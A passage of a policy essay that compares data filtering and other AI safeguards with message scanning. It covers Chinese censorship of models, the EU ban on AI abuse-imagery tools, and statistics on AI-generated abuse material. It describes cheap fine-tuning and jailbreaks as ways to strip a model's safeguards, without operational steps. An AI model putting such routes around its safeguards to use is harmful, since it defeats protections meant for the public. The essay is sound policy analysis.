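They describe data filtering as the most expensive method, with the deepest effect. Keyword filters can remove particular events from the data, while classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Training a finished model to refuse is cheaper but easier to undo. Hidden instructions to the model and filters on its answers are cheaper still, and the company can change them immediately.

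Much of their evidence comes from China, where rules introduced in 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Chinese companies filter "problematic" material out of their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The regulator reportedly makes them prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has also built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models.

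Censorship can also spread to other countries' models without their developers intending it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models withheld information when questioned in simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the training text available in that language, which the Chinese government has heavily influenced.

This is good evidence that a government is using alignment methods for censorship, but weaker evidence that filtering has removed the forbidden knowledge. Journalists saw one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, so the model had almost certainly learned something about the subject. Refusals to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre aren't evidence of ignorance either. Keyword filtering is also so simple that censors would probably have used it without alignment research, though better classifiers could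 make them more thorough.

Anyone with a copy of an open model can try to put the missing history back. The material should be much easier to find than dangerous biology, because ordinary books and newspapers outside China describe the massacre. Collecting it would presumably cost far less than building the WMDP collection.

Ball and Hackemann concentrate on the original developers and largely set aside people who fine-tune models, arguing that they have fewer resources and limited reach. The point about reach is much stronger than the one about resources, which looks weak when fine-tuning can cost so little. Most people will use whichever model their app provides. Those who most need a corrected model would have to suspect that something was missing before they looked for one, and they would have the most trouble downloading it, since China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023.

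Being able to retrain a model cheaply protects people from censorship less than it seems to, because censorship works well if most of the population never sees the forbidden material. A filter that a student can reverse for $50 may therefore be quite effective for censorship, though it is a poor defence against biological weapons, where a safeguard has to hold against the few people determined enough to attack it.

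Even so, the ability to retrain a model is some protection, and tamper-resistant training could weaken it. Ball and Hackemann describe, without endorsing it, the view that jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) are "freedom insurance", like the private networks used to get round internet blocks. Retraining removes safeguards more thoroughly than jailbreaks do. If a method such as TAR ever withstood every attack, a government could require its use to block political history as well as virology. Present methods are nowhere near that robust, but this is where the argument applies most directly to research on open models.

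They don't want alignment research to stop, because they think models without safeguards would do serious harm. They ask for outside audits, competition between developers and more candid discussion of misuse in research papers. They also concede that a government doesn't need alignment methods to censor AI, since it can ban foreign models, as China has done.

Widening a scanner is still more dangerous for the individual. A new list can take effect on phones that people already own, and a match can lead the police to someone's home. Widening a data filter requires a new training run and leaves earlier models unchanged, and its effect on someone who asks about the filtered material is a poor answer. The owner of a hosted model, by contrast, can change its hidden instructions at any time. Ball and Hackemann report that the answers of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, shifted towards Musk's politics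 after apparent changes to its instructions. Someone running a downloaded model can choose their own instructions.

### An AI-generated image in an encrypted chat

Suppose someone downloads an open image model that a stranger has modified to produce child abuse imagery. They make a picture on their own computer and send it through an encrypted app to another person who wants it. Each technology removes a company that might otherwise have intervened.

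The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the organisation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the total includes all these videos, they account for all of the growth, and the number of still images fell by about a third.

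AI imagery is still a small part of what the charity finds. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193. The charity confirmed 311,610 reports of all kinds that year, so about one in 630 contained such imagery. These figures cover what analysts can find or people send them, but the picture in this example would be on two private devices.

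Scanning on the phone against a list of known images would miss the picture because it is new. Adding entries faster wouldn't solve this, since a model can produce new pictures faster than people can review them. The list becomes useful later if an analyst finds the picture and adds it, and other people keep sharing it. Scanning might also catch a known photograph that someone has only sharpened with AI, because the sharpened version would look much like the original.

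A classifier could recognize the new picture but would bring back the problem of false alarms. The recipient wanted the image and won't report it. If the sender instead used the image to threaten the child it depicts, the child would have a reason to report it, and message franking could confirm who sent it. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may not have involved AI.

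The original developer of an image model could have filtered its training data. Removing only illegal pictures would not be enough because, as the Internet Watch Foundation explains, image models can combine things they have learned separately. The developer would probably have to leave out sexual images in general, which would make the model somewhat less useful to artists and medical illustrators.

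Such a filter could have kept the original model from readily producing abuse imagery. It would have done less to stop the stranger who modified the model. Someone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology may struggle to find the documents, but people who trade abuse images already have the kind of material the filter removed. Older, unfiltered models would also remain available, even if hosting sites took down the modified versions they found.

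Filtering would help most with models with new abilities. The jump from 13 videos to 3,443 in a year suggests that offenders adopt such abilities quickly, which leaves developers little time to act after a release.

### What the EU ban adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban certain systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies.

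A company may not supply a system that is intended to make such material. It also may not supply one if two conditions both hold:

- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no "significant technical modification"
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report

The regulation lists "data cleaning" as one possible safeguard, along with refusal training and filters on requests and answers. The ban therefore gives developers of image models a legal reason to filter their training data, but does not require them to.

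**The original developer's position** depends on what counts as a "significant" modification. Neither the new article nor its explanatory recital sets a threshold. Fine-tuning can be cheap and quick, which is an argument for calling it minor, but it also changes what the model can do. If minor fine-tuning doesn't count as significant, the developer of an open model has to plan for it, and no current safeguard reliably withstands it. The law requires only reasonable measures in line with the state of the art, so a developer might comply and people could still misuse the model. If fine-tuning does count as significant, the ban will seldom apply to the developer of a model that somebody else modified.

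The European Commission may settle this in guidelines. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft runs until 8 January 2027. The regulation already accepts that what a provider can do to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example.

The stranger who modified the model has made something for a prohibited purpose. But the AI Act mainly regulates supply in the course of a commercial activity, so it may not cover someone who gives a file away on a forum. The authorities would also have to identify that person.

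**The person who made the picture** is probably not covered either. The ban on use applies to "deployers", and the Act's definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law has to deal with them instead. When the Internet Watch Foundation published its report in March 2026, the EU was still negotiating a directive that would criminalize creating, possessing or distributing models designed to make abuse material. A British bill with a similar offence was close to becoming law. No US federal law explicitly covered such models.

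**The messaging company** gets no new duty from the ban, and the EU's temporary permission to scan messages excludes encrypted ones.

The ban should have more effect on websites that run the model for their users, because an authority can identify and fine a company or block its site. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites for making fake nude pictures were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. It was too early then to judge the law, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools. Those companies can remove apps and advertisements, but not models on people's computers.

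### Where the comparison misleads

A data filter sorts documents that a developer has collected for its own product, while a scanner on a phone examines what people send each other in private and may report them for it. People who favour scanning for illegal pictures could compare it to leaving dangerous documents out of a training set, which hardly anyone objects to, but the comparison makes scanning sound more harmless than it is.

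People who oppose safeguards in open models could also use the comparison, arguing that a built-in restriction treats every owner as a suspect, as a scanner does. But a model with no knowledge of dangerous virology doesn't watch its owner, and the missing knowledge doesn't give hackers a new way into the computer, whereas a scanner is extra software that they might exploit. The objection about censorship also applies to models, with the differences in speed and in harm to the individual described above.

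An encrypted service can still close accounts, respond to reports and update its app. This weakens an argument that supporters of open weights may also make, that society has accepted strong encryption despite its misuse and should accept unrestricted models on the same terms. The argument also depends on the possible harms being similar in size, which is doubtful for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

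Opponents of either restriction can argue, largely correctly, that determined people will get round it. How much this matters depends on whom the restriction has to stop. A scanner that catches only careless offenders can still lead the police to abused children, and a filter that stops only casual users of an image model can still prevent many harmful pictures. But a biological safeguard that stops only careless people mostly stops those who were least likely to succeed anyway.
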